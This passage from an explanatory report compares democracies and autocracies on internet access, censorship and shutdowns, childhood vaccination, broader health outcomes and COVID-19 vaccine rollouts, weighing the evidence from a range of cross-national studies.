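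According to the book, a raw gap remained in 2013, when about 50 per cent of people in democracies used the internet regularly, against 28 per cent in autocracies. Stier and Milner classify regimes differently, so a comparison with 2000 is only rough, but the gap had apparently widened from 10 percentage points to 22, while the ratio of the two rates had fallen from six to less than two. Stier found that other differences between the countries, most obviously income, could account for the remaining gap.

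A gap can behave this way even if no policy changes. New technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt them. In the invented example below, two countries go through the same process, but one starts two years later.

| Year | Early country online | Late country online | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 2% | 3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 50% | 27% | 23 | 1.9 |
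| 16 | 95% | 88% | 7 | 1.1 |

The gap opens and then closes by itself as internet use nears its ceiling. This may explain some of the convergence that Stier found, particularly in the rich Gulf states, where much of the population was online by 2013. It cannot explain all of it, because an average of 28 per cent is far below the ceiling.

One year's data on a limited number of countries can easily miss a gap of a few points between democracies and autocracies. Also, when a poor autocracy starts to hold competitive elections, its low internet use begins to count toward the democratic group, and controls for income may not remove all of that effect.

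The inflated GDP figures that Martinez found are a problem here too. Counts of internet users may be no more reliable, because they come partly from state agencies and telephone companies.

### Censors who expanded the internet

If fear of free information slowed autocrats' adoption of the internet, those who feared it most should have adopted it most slowly. In *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, Rød and Weidmann tested this on 81 autocracies between 1993 and 2010. As an indicator of fear, they used press censorship, which the American organisation Freedom House scores from 0 (none) to 100 (complete).

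Autocracies that censored the press more heavily expanded the internet more, the opposite of what Milner's argument implies. Of two countries with the same share of people online, the one with a censorship score ten points higher would be predicted to have about 0.3 percentage points more of its people online the next year. If the difference in censorship lasted ten years, the model implies a lead of about 4 percentage points, in a sample where the average share online was about 5 per cent.

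Rød and Weidmann's explanation is that the internet can help a ruler as well as threaten one. A government that owns the telephone company can see who reads and writes what. It can also block sites, pay friendly bloggers, and arrest a few critics, which encourages everyone else to censor themselves. The OpenNet Initiative, a research project on filtering, found political or social censorship in 28 of the 34 autocracies it examined. The internet also seems to have done autocrats little harm in this period, since Rød and Weidmann found no effect of internet use on a country's chance of becoming more democratic.

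One weakness of the evidence is that the models' country fixed effects do not remove changes that affected all countries in a given year. Internet use rose almost everywhere after 1993, and if press censorship tightened in many autocracies over the same years, the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Rød and Weidmann reduced this risk by using censorship scores from three years earlier and by checking that internet use did not predict later censorship. The study also compares autocracies only with one another, so democracies may have adopted the internet faster than all of them in the 1990s, and the strictest censors may then have led the other autocracies.

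That combination would fit Stier's account. Autocrats may have hesitated while the internet was unfamiliar, then expanded it once they learned to control it. Milner expected censorship to keep people offline, but it may have made autocrats willing to give them access.

### Access by ethnic group

National averages can conceal who is connected. Weidmann, Benitez Baleato and colleagues, in *Digital discrimination*, studied whether governments favour some ethnic groups over others. International statistics on internet use stop at the national level, and surveys rarely include enough members of each group, so they measured the network itself:

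1. They identified the active parts of the internet in each year from 2004 to 2012, using blocks of about 256 addresses, the size that providers typically assign to an institution or small company. A block counted as active if it exchanged data with customers of a large Swiss internet provider on the sample days.
2. They used a commercial database that translates internet addresses into places to put each block on the map.
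3. They laid this map over another that shows where each ethnic group lives, and counted the active blocks per 1,000 people in each group's area.

The researchers checked the method in provinces of 14 countries where they already knew the share of people online. The number of blocks generally tracked that share closely.

They then used an existing academic list to divide the groups into those with and without a part in national government. Their regressions compare groups only within the same country and year, so differences in national wealth or policy cannot affect the result. They also control for each group's economic output or night-time light, how urban its area is, its roads and terrain, and its distance from the capital.

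Groups excluded from power had about 60 per cent as many active blocks per 1,000 people as groups in government with the same income and location. Without controlling for income and location, the figure is just under 50 per cent, so those two factors explain less than half of the shortfall. Excluded groups were also more likely to have no coverage. Their relative position improved slightly over the period, though the absolute gap grew as the network expanded.

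Two different policies could produce this result. A government might favour its own supporters' regions, as the South African state did when Eskom gave priority to the ANC's core areas, or it might deliberately keep the internet from groups that could rebel. Weidmann and colleagues cannot tell which it was. They did find that excluded groups with more internet access were generally no more likely to turn to collective violence, except among the poorest, so a government that withheld access for fear of rebellion was usually overestimating the risk.

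The measure may also exaggerate the coverage of groups that live near the capital, because a block of addresses may belong to a company with its registered office there and its customers elsewhere. It may have missed some users in poor and remote groups, because their most likely way online was by mobile phone, and mobile networks often put many customers behind a few shared addresses. This second problem was growing by 2012.

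Democracy does not seem to remove the bias. Weidmann and colleagues estimated that democracies which shut a group out of power treated it about as badly as autocracies did. But exclusion affects fewer people in democracies, where excluded groups make up an average of 6 per cent of the population, compared with 21 per cent elsewhere. If exclusion reduces a group's coverage by 40 per cent, it lowers the national average by about 2 per cent in a typical democracy and 8 per cent in a typical autocracy.

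The theory of winning coalitions predicts this. An elected government has to look after the voters it needs, but a minority that no governing party needs gains little from having a vote. The figures do not show that elections cause governments to include more groups, however, because countries with fewer or less hostile ethnic divisions may find it easier to become and remain democracies.

### Filtered and interrupted access

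The studies so far count a person as online whether or not the government restricts what that person can see. In Milner's data, a user is anyone with access to the worldwide network. Yet in 2002 China was blocking nearly 19,000 of about 200,000 websites that researchers tested. Stier's book therefore treats internet access and internet freedom as separate outcomes with separate explanations.

Filtering hardly affects people who want to check prices, send photographs or renew a licence. Some autocracies are very good at providing online government services. Bahrain and Singapore were among the top ten countries in a 2014 United Nations ranking of online government. Journalists and opposition organisers lose much more from filtering, and may be worse off with an internet connection than without one. During protests in Ukraine in early 2014, participants received a text message telling them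 that they had been registered as taking part in a mass disturbance.

A censored connection provides most of the internet's economic benefits, so for those benefits Stier's finding that autocracies caught up needs little qualification. But counting users overstates the access to political information that autocracies have provided. *Internet Filtering in Authoritarian Regimes* (Schneier 2017) reproduces the abstract of a study of 34 autocracies in which monarchy was one of the characteristics associated with the level of filtering. Monarchies are also the autocracies that had overtaken democracies in internet access.

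Internet shutdowns take away both kinds of benefit. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) is the latest yearly report on shutdowns from Access Now, a digital rights organisation, for #KeepItOn, a campaign by more than 366 groups in 106 countries. It documents at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most since the count began (Access Now, *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*, 2026). The total for 2024 was 304 in 55 countries, according to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* (2026), which adds that conflict was the most common trigger for the third year running. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, has also warned that governments increasingly cut access during protests and elections (UN Geneva, 2026).

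Internet shutdowns are concentrated in a few places. Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021, had at least 95 in 2025, or three in every ten worldwide, according to CADE's *Global internet shutdowns reach record high in 2025, report finds*. The Wire's *India, Asia Pacific and the surge of internet shutdowns in 2025* puts the Asia-Pacific total at 195, which leaves 118 for the other 41 countries on the list, an average of fewer than three each.

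The number of shutdowns depends heavily on the definition. *Internet Shutdowns*, a tracker run by the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the internet, lists only 96 in 14 countries from January 2025 to early 2026. They total 23,450 hours, an average of about ten days each. The tracker's estimate of lost output over twelve months is $83 million, which is tiny compared with the world economy, so economic damage may be a poor measure of how much a shutdown harms people.

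The timing of an internet shutdown matters more than its length. Tanzania cut off the internet for five days during its October 2025 election, according to Access Now. That is 1.4 per cent of a year, so it would barely change a yearly average of access, but those were the days when Tanzanians most needed to find out what was happening at the polls. Iran went almost completely offline on 8 January 2026 during widespread protests, and the blackout had lasted more than 90 hours when TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world’s population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026) reported it.

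### Shutdowns under elected governments

Elected governments also shut down the internet. The Wire's article lists seven countries that had their first recorded shutdown in 2025, including Lithuania, Panama and the United States as well as autocracies such as Angola and Cambodia. A listed shutdown may have been brief or local, so Lithuania's inclusion does not make it comparable to Myanmar. India is a more serious case. The Internet Society's tracker includes a regional shutdown in the state of Rajasthan, where the authorities suspended both mobile and broadband service. Rajasthan's government is elected, however one classifies India as a whole.

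Milner wrote that elected leaders who tried to restrict the internet would face "near certain eviction from office". That may be true of a permanent, nationwide restriction such as China's, but it does not seem true of a temporary one in a single region, which most of the country's voters will never notice. Voters may also support a shutdown if the government presents it as a way to stop a riot.

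An elected government's restraint in controlling the internet may not last. Turkey's government rejected a closed national network in the 1990s, but by 2013 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, was calling social media "the worst menace to society".

### Saudi Arabia and Greece

Saudi Arabia and Greece show how much the answer depends on the date and the measure used. Milner mentions both as well-off countries that were slow to get online. In 2000, fewer than 10 per cent of Greeks and fewer than 1 per cent of Saudis used the internet. On those figures Greece, the democracy, was well ahead, as the theory predicts, although it trailed most other rich democracies.

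By 2013 Saudi Arabia had about 15 million internet users, roughly half its population. From 1993 to 2010 its press censorship score averaged 80, compared with 69 for all autocracies, so it was one of the heavy censors that Rød and Weidmann found expanding the internet. They use it as their example of a government that spread the technology widely and kept control of the country, partly by using the network to watch for dissent and promote approved values.

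## Childhood vaccines

The main cross-national comparison of childhood vaccination found higher rates in autocracies than in democracies. The theory of winning coalitions would predict the opposite, since much of the benefit of vaccination is public. A vaccinated child also protects unvaccinated neighbours. Hardly any ruler has reason to fear a measles vaccine in the way autocrats had reason to fear the internet.

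### Where autocracies came out ahead

*Immunization in developing countries* (Gauri and Khaleghian, 2002) examines why some low- and middle-income countries run stronger vaccination programmes than others. It uses three measures: the share of infants who received the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), known as DTP; the share who received the measles vaccine; and whether a country had adopted the newer hepatitis B vaccine. A health ministry can adopt a vaccine with one decision, but coverage depends on thousands of clinics and millions of parents. DTP takes three doses, so the share of children who complete the course, called DTP3 coverage, is a good test of whether a health service can reach the same child repeatedly.

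Democracies tended to have lower vaccination coverage than autocracies. The gap was absent among low-income countries, so it must come from the middle-income ones. Changes in global policy and contact with international agencies, rather than regime type, mattered most. Countries with better institutions and higher incomes had higher coverage and were more ready to adopt new vaccines.

These results contradict the claim that democracies do better, but they show no advantage for autocracies in the poorest countries, where a missed vaccine is most dangerous. The middle-income gap may also be partly an illusion. When the Soviet Union broke up, its health services decayed and diphtheria returned on a large scale, just as many of its successor states were holding their first competitive elections. A comparison that includes those years could make elections appear responsible for damage caused by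 the state's collapse.

The other reason is false reporting. Martinez found that poor autocracies began to exaggerate their GDP only after they became too rich to qualify for aid. Autocracies could inflate their vaccination figures in a similar way. Donors pay for household surveys mostly in poor countries, where the surveys expose inflated figures, so middle-income autocracies face fewer checks. This would make autocracies appear to lead in middle-income countries but not in poor ones, the pattern Gauri and Khaleghian found. This is only a conjecture, but it is hard to rule out without survey data from the same countries.

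### Officials and voters

Gauri and Khaleghian suggest that officials who run health services tend to favour vaccination, and that autocracies may leave them freer to pursue it. This makes sense because experts mostly agree about childhood vaccines and the basic ones are cheap, but parents seldom press for them. Vaccinating a child can take a morning's walk to a clinic and cause a fever, and parents don't see the illness it prevents.

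The reward also shrinks as other families vaccinate. Where nobody is immune, one person with measles infects about 15 others. The disease dies out once each case infects fewer than one other person, so the share of people who are immune has to exceed

1 − 1/15 ≈ 93 per cent

The measles vaccine does not work in every child, so health agencies aim for 95 per cent coverage. In a community with that coverage, a family can skip the vaccine at little risk, but if enough families do so, measles comes back.

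Politicians can claim credit for a new power line more easily than for preventing measles, because nobody can identify the children who would have caught it. An elected minister with a small budget therefore has some reason to prefer the power line. Health officials who do not depend on votes can pursue vaccine coverage for its own sake if the ruler lets them. Most autocrats probably will, because vaccination threatens nobody in the winning coalition and foreign donors often pay for much of it.

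Gauri and Khaleghian found other signs that the public's wishes have little effect on vaccination coverage in these countries. Average coverage did not rise after outbreaks of diphtheria, pertussis or measles, as it should have if parents' fear drove it. Overall, coverage depended more on what health services supplied than on what families demanded.

*Decentralization and Public Services* (Khaleghian, 2003), a companion study, only partly fits this reading. It followed 140 low- and middle-income countries from 1980 to 1997. Among low-income countries, measles and DTP3 coverage was on average 8.5 per cent higher in decentralised countries than in centralised ones. Middle-income countries did not share this advantage. Local control therefore seems to have worked better than central control in the poorer countries, but local governments need not be elected, so the study is only indirect evidence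 about democracy.

### Scares in free societies

In rich countries, where almost every family lives near a clinic, demand matters much more. During the 1970s some doctors publicly questioned whether the whooping cough vaccine was safe or still necessary, and the press took up the story. Vaccination coverage fell from 81 to 31 per cent in Britain and from 90 to 12 per cent in Sweden. Britain then had large outbreaks of whooping cough, and its coverage took more than a decade to recover. Sweden stopped using the vaccine in 1979.

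Sen argued that a free press helps a democratic government learn of its failures. The same freedom allowed an alarm about a useful vaccine to spread, and governments that relied on persuasion could do little about it. An autocracy can keep such a story out of the newspapers and order parents to have their children vaccinated. Communist Hungary and East Germany kept their whooping cough coverage high throughout, but so did the United States, which has a free press and also uses compulsion, requiring vaccines for school entry. A free press evidently does not make a collapse in coverage inevitable. Censorship would also hide evidence that a vaccine really was harmful.

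Britain and Sweden cannot explain Gauri and Khaleghian's result, because neither was in their sample of low- and middle-income countries. But public doubt may matter more in middle-income countries now than it did in the period they studied. According to UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026), coverage is slipping in some middle- and high-income countries where vaccines are easy to get, partly because of shifting political commitment, structural problems and growing hesitancy. In South Africa, the share of infants who get a first DTP dose has fallen by 20 percentage points since 2019. Extending the vote there brought electricity to more homes, but three decades of elections have not prevented this fall. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, first-dose measles coverage rose more than anywhere else in the region in 2024, then fell by 23 percentage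 points in 2025.

American coverage has also declined in recent years. Lin and Mirsattari (2026), in *Political polarization, educational attainment, and childhood vaccination coverage in the United States*, tested whether it varies with each state's party politics. Gauri and Khaleghian assume in their explanation that politicians are roughly indifferent to vaccines. Where parties compete over vaccination, elections may raise or lower coverage depending on who wins.

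### Wider measures of health

Studies of health in general favour democracy much more. In the broadest, Tara Templin and colleagues examined 170 countries from 1990 to 2019. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Democracies Linked To Greater Universal Health Coverage Compared With Autocracies*, more democratic countries spent more public money on health and came closer to universal health coverage, in which everyone can get essential services without financial hardship. The link was strongest in low-income countries, and free and fair elections accounted for most of it. Democracies were also more likely to maintain coverage during a recession.

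Wigley, Dieleman and colleagues (2020), in *Autocratisation and universal health coverage*, studied 17 countries that became more autocratic. They compared each one with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of countries drawn from 119 that had not become more autocratic. Suppose that before the change a country's life expectancy matched a blend of 60 per cent of one country and 40 per cent of another. If the blend later reaches 67 years and the country only 65, the estimated effect of autocratisation is a loss of two years. The autocratising countries did worse than their synthetic controls on life expectancy, effective coverage of health services and how much patients had to pay themselves. The method works only if nothing else affected health in those countries at the same time, and governments often become more autocratic during crises that would harm health anyway.

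The most detailed evidence on child deaths comes from *The impact of democracy and media freedom on under-5 mortality, 1961–2011* (Wigley and Akkoyunlu-Wigley, 2017), which covers 167 countries. It takes account of Ross's criticisms by estimating missing data statistically and using country fixed effects. It also measures democracy differently, multiplying the percentage of the whole population that votes by the country's Polity score, rescaled so that the most democratic countries get 1. If 40 per cent of the population votes, a full democracy scores 40 and the harshest one-party state scores about 2.

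Each extra point was associated with about 0.36 per cent fewer deaths before age five, so a country that moved from 0 to 40 would have about 13 per cent fewer of these deaths. When Wigley and Akkoyunlu-Wigley entered turnout and the Polity score separately, turnout was clearly significant and the Polity score narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. This may help explain why Ross, who relied on Polity, found so little.

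Like Sen, they expected a free press to help, partly because it tells voters when officials are hiding failures. Their estimates support this but have an awkward implication. The table shows the difference in child deaths predicted by their coefficients, compared with an autocracy that scores 0 and has no free media.

| Democracy score | Without free media | With free media |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −6% | −2% |
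| 35 | −10% | −10% |
| 50 | −14% | −17% |

Free media are associated with fewer child deaths only where the democracy score is above about 35. In a poor country where half the population is too young to vote, even a 70 per cent turnout among adults gives a score of 35 at most. These figures suggest that press freedom does little for children in the countries where most child deaths occur. The interaction between media and democracy also disappeared when Wigley and Akkoyunlu-Wigley controlled for the previous year's death rate, though the link between democracy and fewer child deaths remained. They suggest that their yes-or-no measure of media freedom changes too rarely to show effects from one year to the next.

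### How both results can hold

Vaccines prevent only some child deaths. Infectious diseases caused about 52 per cent of deaths among under-fives in 2013, according to figures cited by Wigley and Akkoyunlu-Wigley. Pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria were the largest infectious causes of death. Undernutrition contributed to about 45 per cent of child deaths in 2011. Clean water, antibiotics, rehydration salts and food prevent many deaths that the standard vaccines do not.

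A democracy can have lower child mortality than a similar autocracy even if it vaccinates fewer children. In an invented example, the democracy leaves 50 more of every 1,000 children unvaccinated, and the diseases in question kill 2 per cent of the unvaccinated, which adds one death. If the democracy's better water and clinics prevent five other deaths, its child mortality is still lower by four deaths per 1,000 children. An index of health coverage can also hide low vaccination, since it averages vaccination with many other services.

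Foreign aid probably matters too. Earlier studies of life expectancy and child mortality had given contradictory results, so *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, 2019) separated deaths by cause in 170 countries. WJCT's news report on the study, *Good News About Democracy*, says that democracy made a significant difference to chronic conditions such as heart disease, and that the difference vanished without free and fair elections. Chronic illness needs years of check-ups and a steady supply of medicine. It accounted for 58 per cent of death and disability in low-income countries in 2016 but received only 2 per cent of international health aid, so national governments had to pay for treatment themselves.

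Outside agencies supply money, vaccines and targets for childhood vaccination, and a visiting team can protect a child in minutes. Pressure from donors can substitute for pressure from voters, which fits Gauri and Khaleghian's finding that global policy and contact with international agencies mattered most. *Democracy is not enough*, which combines statistics with fieldwork in Bangladesh and three Indian states, similarly found that regime type had only a minor influence on how social goods reached people, while international involvement had a very large one. However, *Barriers to child vaccination (2024)*, which covers 76 developing countries from 2000 to 2019, identifies international sanctions, particularly American ones, as an obstacle to vaccination. Sanctions fall mostly on autocracies, so some autocracies may have low coverage for reasons unrelated to how they run their clinics.

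The two studies' results conflict only in middle-income countries. In low-income countries, Templin and colleagues found democracy's advantage strongest, and Gauri and Khaleghian found no advantage for autocracies. Even in middle-income countries, the results are not directly comparable, because Gauri and Khaleghian counted vaccinated infants while Templin and colleagues measured the health system as a whole.

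Timing may explain some of the rest. *The Influence of Democracy on Health Outcomes (2026)*, a review, concludes that political liberalisation improves access to public services almost at once but lowers infant mortality slowly, with two thirds of the effect appearing within 30 years. Wigley and Akkoyunlu-Wigley report faster gains in eleven African countries that democratised between 1990 and 2000, compared with neighbours that stayed autocratic. The democratising countries began with higher child mortality, started to close the gap shortly before the transition and had lower mortality than their neighbours after seven years. An improvement that began before the first free election is hard to attribute to voters, though rulers may already have been trying to win their support.

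No later study seems to have repeated Gauri and Khaleghian's comparison of regimes with the same outcomes and newer data. The most relevant later studies examine other questions. *Exploring trends and determinants of basic childhood vaccination coverage*, for instance, tracks five vaccine doses in 94 countries from 1980 to 2020 and finds that coverage rises with income and with the share of births attended by trained staff, but it does not focus on regime type. The finding that autocracies vaccinate more children therefore rests largely on data from before 2002.

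### Which children miss out

A country's vaccination rate can be high even when its poorest children get no vaccines. *Country-level predictors of vaccination coverage and inequalities in Gavi-supported countries* (Arsenault, Johri and colleagues, 2017) covers 45 countries supported by Gavi, the international alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries. It uses household surveys from 2005 to 2014 and measures inequality with the slope index of inequality. To calculate the index, researchers rank all children by household wealth, fit a line through their vaccination rates, and take the difference between its two ends. If the line rises from 60 per cent for the poorest to 90 per cent for the richest, the index is 30 percentage points.

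Arsenault and colleagues found that DTP3 coverage was higher and more equal in countries that were politically stable, treated women more equally and had less territory to cover. Gaps in coverage were also narrower where patients paid less out of pocket, where health received more outside funding, and where national coverage was higher. The link with national coverage is partly arithmetic, because if average coverage is 95 per cent, coverage among the poorer half of children cannot be below 90 per cent. These findings provide little evidence for or against an effect of elections, since long-lived autocracies can be very stable and new democracies are often unstable.

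Inequality within households matters too. *Gender-Related Inequality in Childhood Immunization Coverage* compared children of more and less socially independent women in 52 low- and middle-income countries. In the median country, DTP3 coverage was 12.3 percentage points higher among children of the most independent third of women than among children of the least independent third. Adjusting for other differences between the women reduced the gap to 7.4 points. A woman who can vote may still need someone's permission to take a baby to a clinic.

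Gaps in coverage also differ when measured by the full set of vaccines. *Inequalities in full immunization coverage*, which compared rich and poor households in 86 countries, counted a child as fully immunized only after one dose against tuberculosis, one against measles, three of DTP and three against polio. If each of the four vaccines reaches 90 per cent of children, full coverage could be anywhere from 60 per cent, if different children miss each vaccine, to 90 per cent, if the same children miss all four.

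War may now matter more than any of this. According to UNICEF, more than half of the children who received no vaccines in 2025 lived in fragile or conflict-affected countries, which have only about a third of the world's children. A child there is therefore at least twice as likely to be unvaccinated as a child elsewhere. Coverage can still rise during a conflict, as it did in Sudan, where the share of children receiving a first DTP dose rose by 35 percentage points in 2025, the largest gain in the world, once health workers could reach more of them.

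### The latest figures and how far to trust them

The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF estimate that 90 per cent of the world's infants received a first dose of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) vaccine in 2025, and 85 per cent completed all three doses. Both rates were one percentage point higher than in 2024 and one point lower than in 2019. About 13.5 million infants received no vaccines. Measles coverage was 84 per cent for the first dose and 77 per cent for the second, far short of the 95 per cent needed to prevent outbreaks, and 57 countries had large or disruptive measles outbreaks. A hundred countries have kept three-dose DTP coverage at 90 per cent or higher since 2019. Among countries below that level in 2019, coverage has improved in 30 and stagnated or fallen in 65.

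These estimates start from what governments report, and a government can overstate coverage without lying. Officials usually divide the number of doses clinics gave by the number of infants they believe the country has. If clinics vaccinated 90,000 infants and the census office expected 100,000 births, reported coverage is 90 per cent. If there were actually 120,000 births, true coverage is 75 per cent. Household surveys avoid the problem by asking families and checking children's vaccination cards, and they usually find lower coverage than the official counts.

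Financial incentives can make the error worse. In its early years Gavi paid countries a bonus for each additional child they reported vaccinating, which gave elected and unelected governments alike a reason to exaggerate. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives (2008)*, which examined DTP3 in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006, found troubling gaps between reported and surveyed numbers in countries that received aid money. Most of Gauri and Khaleghian's evidence predates the bonuses, so any exaggeration in that evidence had some other motive, such as meeting the targets of the worldwide vaccination drive of the 1980s.

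WHO and UNICEF correct reported figures where they have surveys to check them against. Independent estimates also exist, including those in *Global, regional, and national trends in routine childhood vaccination coverage* (GBD 2023 Vaccine Coverage Collaborators, 2025), which cover 1980 to 2023. All these estimates need surveys, but countries completed and submitted only 18 national surveys for the latest round, compared with 50 in 2024 and an average of 33 a year between 2015 and 2019. With fewer surveys, a comparison of regimes depends more heavily on governments' own figures. A rise of a point or two in a country without a recent survey is weak evidence that more children were vaccinated.

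## COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines make regimes easier to compare than power grids do, because almost every country got the same new technology within about a year. Aida and Shoji (2022), in *Cross-country evidence on the role of national governance in boosting COVID-19 vaccination*, studied 167 countries that had not developed a vaccine. These countries gave their first dose in late February 2021 on average, with a standard deviation of about six weeks. Voters also followed this campaign closely, while childhood vaccination often gets little public attention, so if elections push governments to deliver, the effect should show up in COVID-19 vaccination.

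### The raw correlation

*Correlation of geopolitics, education, democracy with COVID-19 vaccination rate* (Chakhunashvili, Chakhunashvili and colleagues, 2024) compared vaccination rates with the Democracy Index, the Economist Intelligence Unit's rating of countries from 0 to 10. Across about 165 countries, the correlation between the index and the share of people with two doses was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Each extra point on the index was associated with about 5 percentage points more coverage, so a country scoring 9 would have about 36 points more than one scoring 2.

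Coverage correlated more strongly, at 0.67, with the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Developed countries also tend to be more democratic, so the two correlations overlap. The formula for a partial correlation gives the link with democracy that remains when development is held constant:

(0.48 − 0.67 × r) / √((1 − 0.67²) × (1 − r²))

Here r is the correlation between the two indexes. The remaining link is a little over 0.2 if r is 0.5, and about 0.13 if r is 0.6. Most of the raw correlation would then reflect development.

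The figures for individual countries also show how loose the relationship is.

| Country | Democracy Index | People with two doses |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8.8 | 76% |
| Chile | 8.2 | 93% |
| United States | 7.9 | 69% |
| Jamaica | 7.1 | 25% |
| Bulgaria | 6.5 | 30% |
| Vietnam | 2.7 | 88% |
| Burundi | 2.1 | 0.2% |
| Yemen | 2.0 | 3% |
| China | 1.9 | 91% |

Every country that scored 8 or more for democracy had coverage between 69 and 93 per cent. Among countries that scored below 4, coverage ran from 0.2 per cent in Burundi to 99 per cent in Qatar. Min found the same pattern in electricity, where autocracies varied far more than long-lived democracies. One likely reason is that a ruler's opinion matters more where nobody can overrule it. Tanzania's president, John Magufuli, declared the country free of COVID-19 in May 2020, and vaccination began there only after he died the next year.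 By 2023, 46 per cent of Tanzanians had two doses.

The data exaggerate the link with democracy in two ways. Coverage is measured as a share of the whole population, including children, whom many campaigns reached late or not at all. If 45 per cent of people are under 15 and only older people are eligible, coverage cannot exceed 55 per cent. Countries with such young populations are mostly poor, and few are full democracies. The Democracy Index also includes how well a government functions, so a country's score partly reflects state capacity.

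### What survives the controls

Aida and Shoji measured governance by combining six World Bank ratings: voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, rule of law and control of corruption. They controlled for income per head, population, earlier infections and membership of an international body that sets standards for medicines. A country one standard deviation better on the combined score gave its first dose 9 days sooner. By the end of July 2021 it had given 12 more doses per 100 people, when the average country had given 46. Among countries outside the OECD, the differences were slightly larger, at 11 days and 13 doses.

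Good governance therefore mattered in addition to money, but the study cannot show that democracy did. Only one of the six ratings, voice and accountability, measures anything close to democracy. The six are also so closely correlated that one combined score captures 85 per cent of their variation. When Aida and Shoji tested each rating separately, government effectiveness had the strongest link with both speed and doses, though the differences between ratings were small. They suggest that the advantage went mostly to democratic countries, but their sample leaves out vaccine producers, including China and Cuba, two autocracies with very high coverage.

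Ngo, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *How education and GDP drive the COVID-19 vaccination campaign*, tested whether regime type was related to the speed of vaccination in 118 countries. They counted the days each country took to get from its first dose to 10, 20 and 30 doses per 100 people. They used the Economist Intelligence Unit's four classes of regime, in which a "hybrid" regime holds elections with substantial irregularities. The table shows how the other classes differed from authoritarian countries, after controls for income, schooling, infections, vaccine purchases and other factors. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant.

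| Regime | Days to 10 doses per 100 people | Days to 30 doses per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Full democracy | 21 fewer | 21 fewer* |
| Flawed democracy | 16 fewer | 1 more* |
| Hybrid regime | 35 fewer | 6 fewer* |

Authoritarian countries were slow to scale up, but hybrid regimes reached 10 doses fastest, so speed did not rise steadily with democracy. By 20 doses, no difference between regimes was significant, and income had become much more important. At 30 doses, regime type accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation the model explained, and income for about 35 per cent.

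The early lead also depends on the method. Ngo and colleagues weighted countries by population, so the largest ones had great influence. When they counted all countries equally, most of the early gaps were no longer significant. But controlling for vaccine purchases may hide part of what democracies did, if they bought sooner and in larger quantities. Without the controls for purchases, infections and vaccination policy, the lead of flawed democracies at 10 doses grew from 16 to 39 days.

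The figures for 30 doses leave out the 27 countries that had not reached that threshold by October 2021. Ngo and colleagues included them by using a survival model, which estimates each country's chance of reaching the threshold at any given time. Full democracies were 1.4 times as likely to reach it as authoritarian countries, but the margin of error ran from half as likely to four times as likely.

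Once doses were plentiful, people's reluctance to take them often limited coverage. The United States, Britain, Germany and Israel were among the first to start vaccinating, yet on 13 January 2022 only 62 per cent of people in the United States, 70 per cent in Britain, 71 per cent in Germany and 64 per cent in Israel had received a full course, according to a research summary on VoxEU, an economic policy site. By November 2021, 46 countries had overtaken the United States, including democratic Brazil and autocratic China.

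*Determinants of COVID-19 vaccination coverage* (Varbanova et al., 2024) compared 53 possible influences on vaccination in 61 European and OECD countries, where governments could generally get enough vaccine. It measured coverage of first doses by June 2021, full courses by December 2021 and boosters by June 2022. Democracy, measured by Polity, was associated with slightly lower first-dose coverage and had almost no association with coverage of later doses. Coverage was higher where governments imposed stricter anti-COVID measures, where more people lived in towns, and where people perceived less corruption. Countries with older populations vaccinated faster at first.

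We can learn little about autocracies from this result, because the sample contains few of them and many rich democracies have the same top Polity score. The estimate for each influence is also fragile, because there are 53 influences and only 61 countries. The estimates do suggest that differences in vaccination among rich countries had little to do with how democratic they were.

### Who came first

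Vaccines were scarce at first, so governments had to decide on an order. Vaccaro, Hale and Petherick (2026), in *COVID-19 vaccination policies around the world*, compared the plans of 185 countries by how finely they divided the population. Each plan's score is the average of two numbers: the groups it named, as a share of 52 possible groups, and the separate tiers in the queue, also as a share of 52. New Zealand's plan of March 2021 named 42 groups in 13 tiers, which gives

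(42/52 + 13/52) / 2 ≈ 0.53

Malta's final plan named only 36 groups but put each in its own tier, so it scores higher, at 0.69. Vaccaro and colleagues then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

Democracies wrote more finely graded plans. With full controls, a move from 0.2 to 0.8 on the V-Dem index was associated with a rise of about 0.18 in the score. State capacity, measured by how rigorous and impartial public officials were, had no significant effect once democracy was in the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that politicians decided what went into the plans, and that capable officials mattered more for carrying them out. Clean elections seemed to explain more of the link between democracy and the plans than citizens' freedom to organise and speak did. All the factors together explained only a quarter of the variation in plans.

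A more detailed priority plan is not necessarily fairer. About 97 per cent of countries gave priority to health workers, and more than 90 per cent did so for people aged 65 and over, so most autocracies agreed with democracies about the groups at greatest risk. The extra detail mainly concerned smaller groups. Only nine countries gave refugees and migrants any priority, and the only two that put them in the first tier, Rwanda and Yemen, were not democracies. Dozens of tiers can also slow a vaccination campaign. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that elected leaders may like detailed plans as a way to show concern for many groups of voters.

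Vaccaro and colleagues found that countries with more detailed plans had higher coverage in mid-2022. Richer countries had both more detailed plans and more vaccine, so this simple correlation cannot show that the plans caused the higher coverage.

Total coverage is also a poor guide to whether a campaign reached the people most likely to die. China started its mass campaign with people aged 18 to 59 and extended it to older people months later. Its total coverage eventually exceeded that of almost every democracy. Yet in November 2022, its National Health Commission reported that only about two thirds of people over 80 had completed the initial course, and about 40 per cent had received a booster. Hong Kong was rich and well administered, and it offered free vaccines from early 2021, but most of its residents over 80 had not had two doses when the Omicron variant arrived a year later. For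 several weeks its death rate was among the highest of the pandemic.

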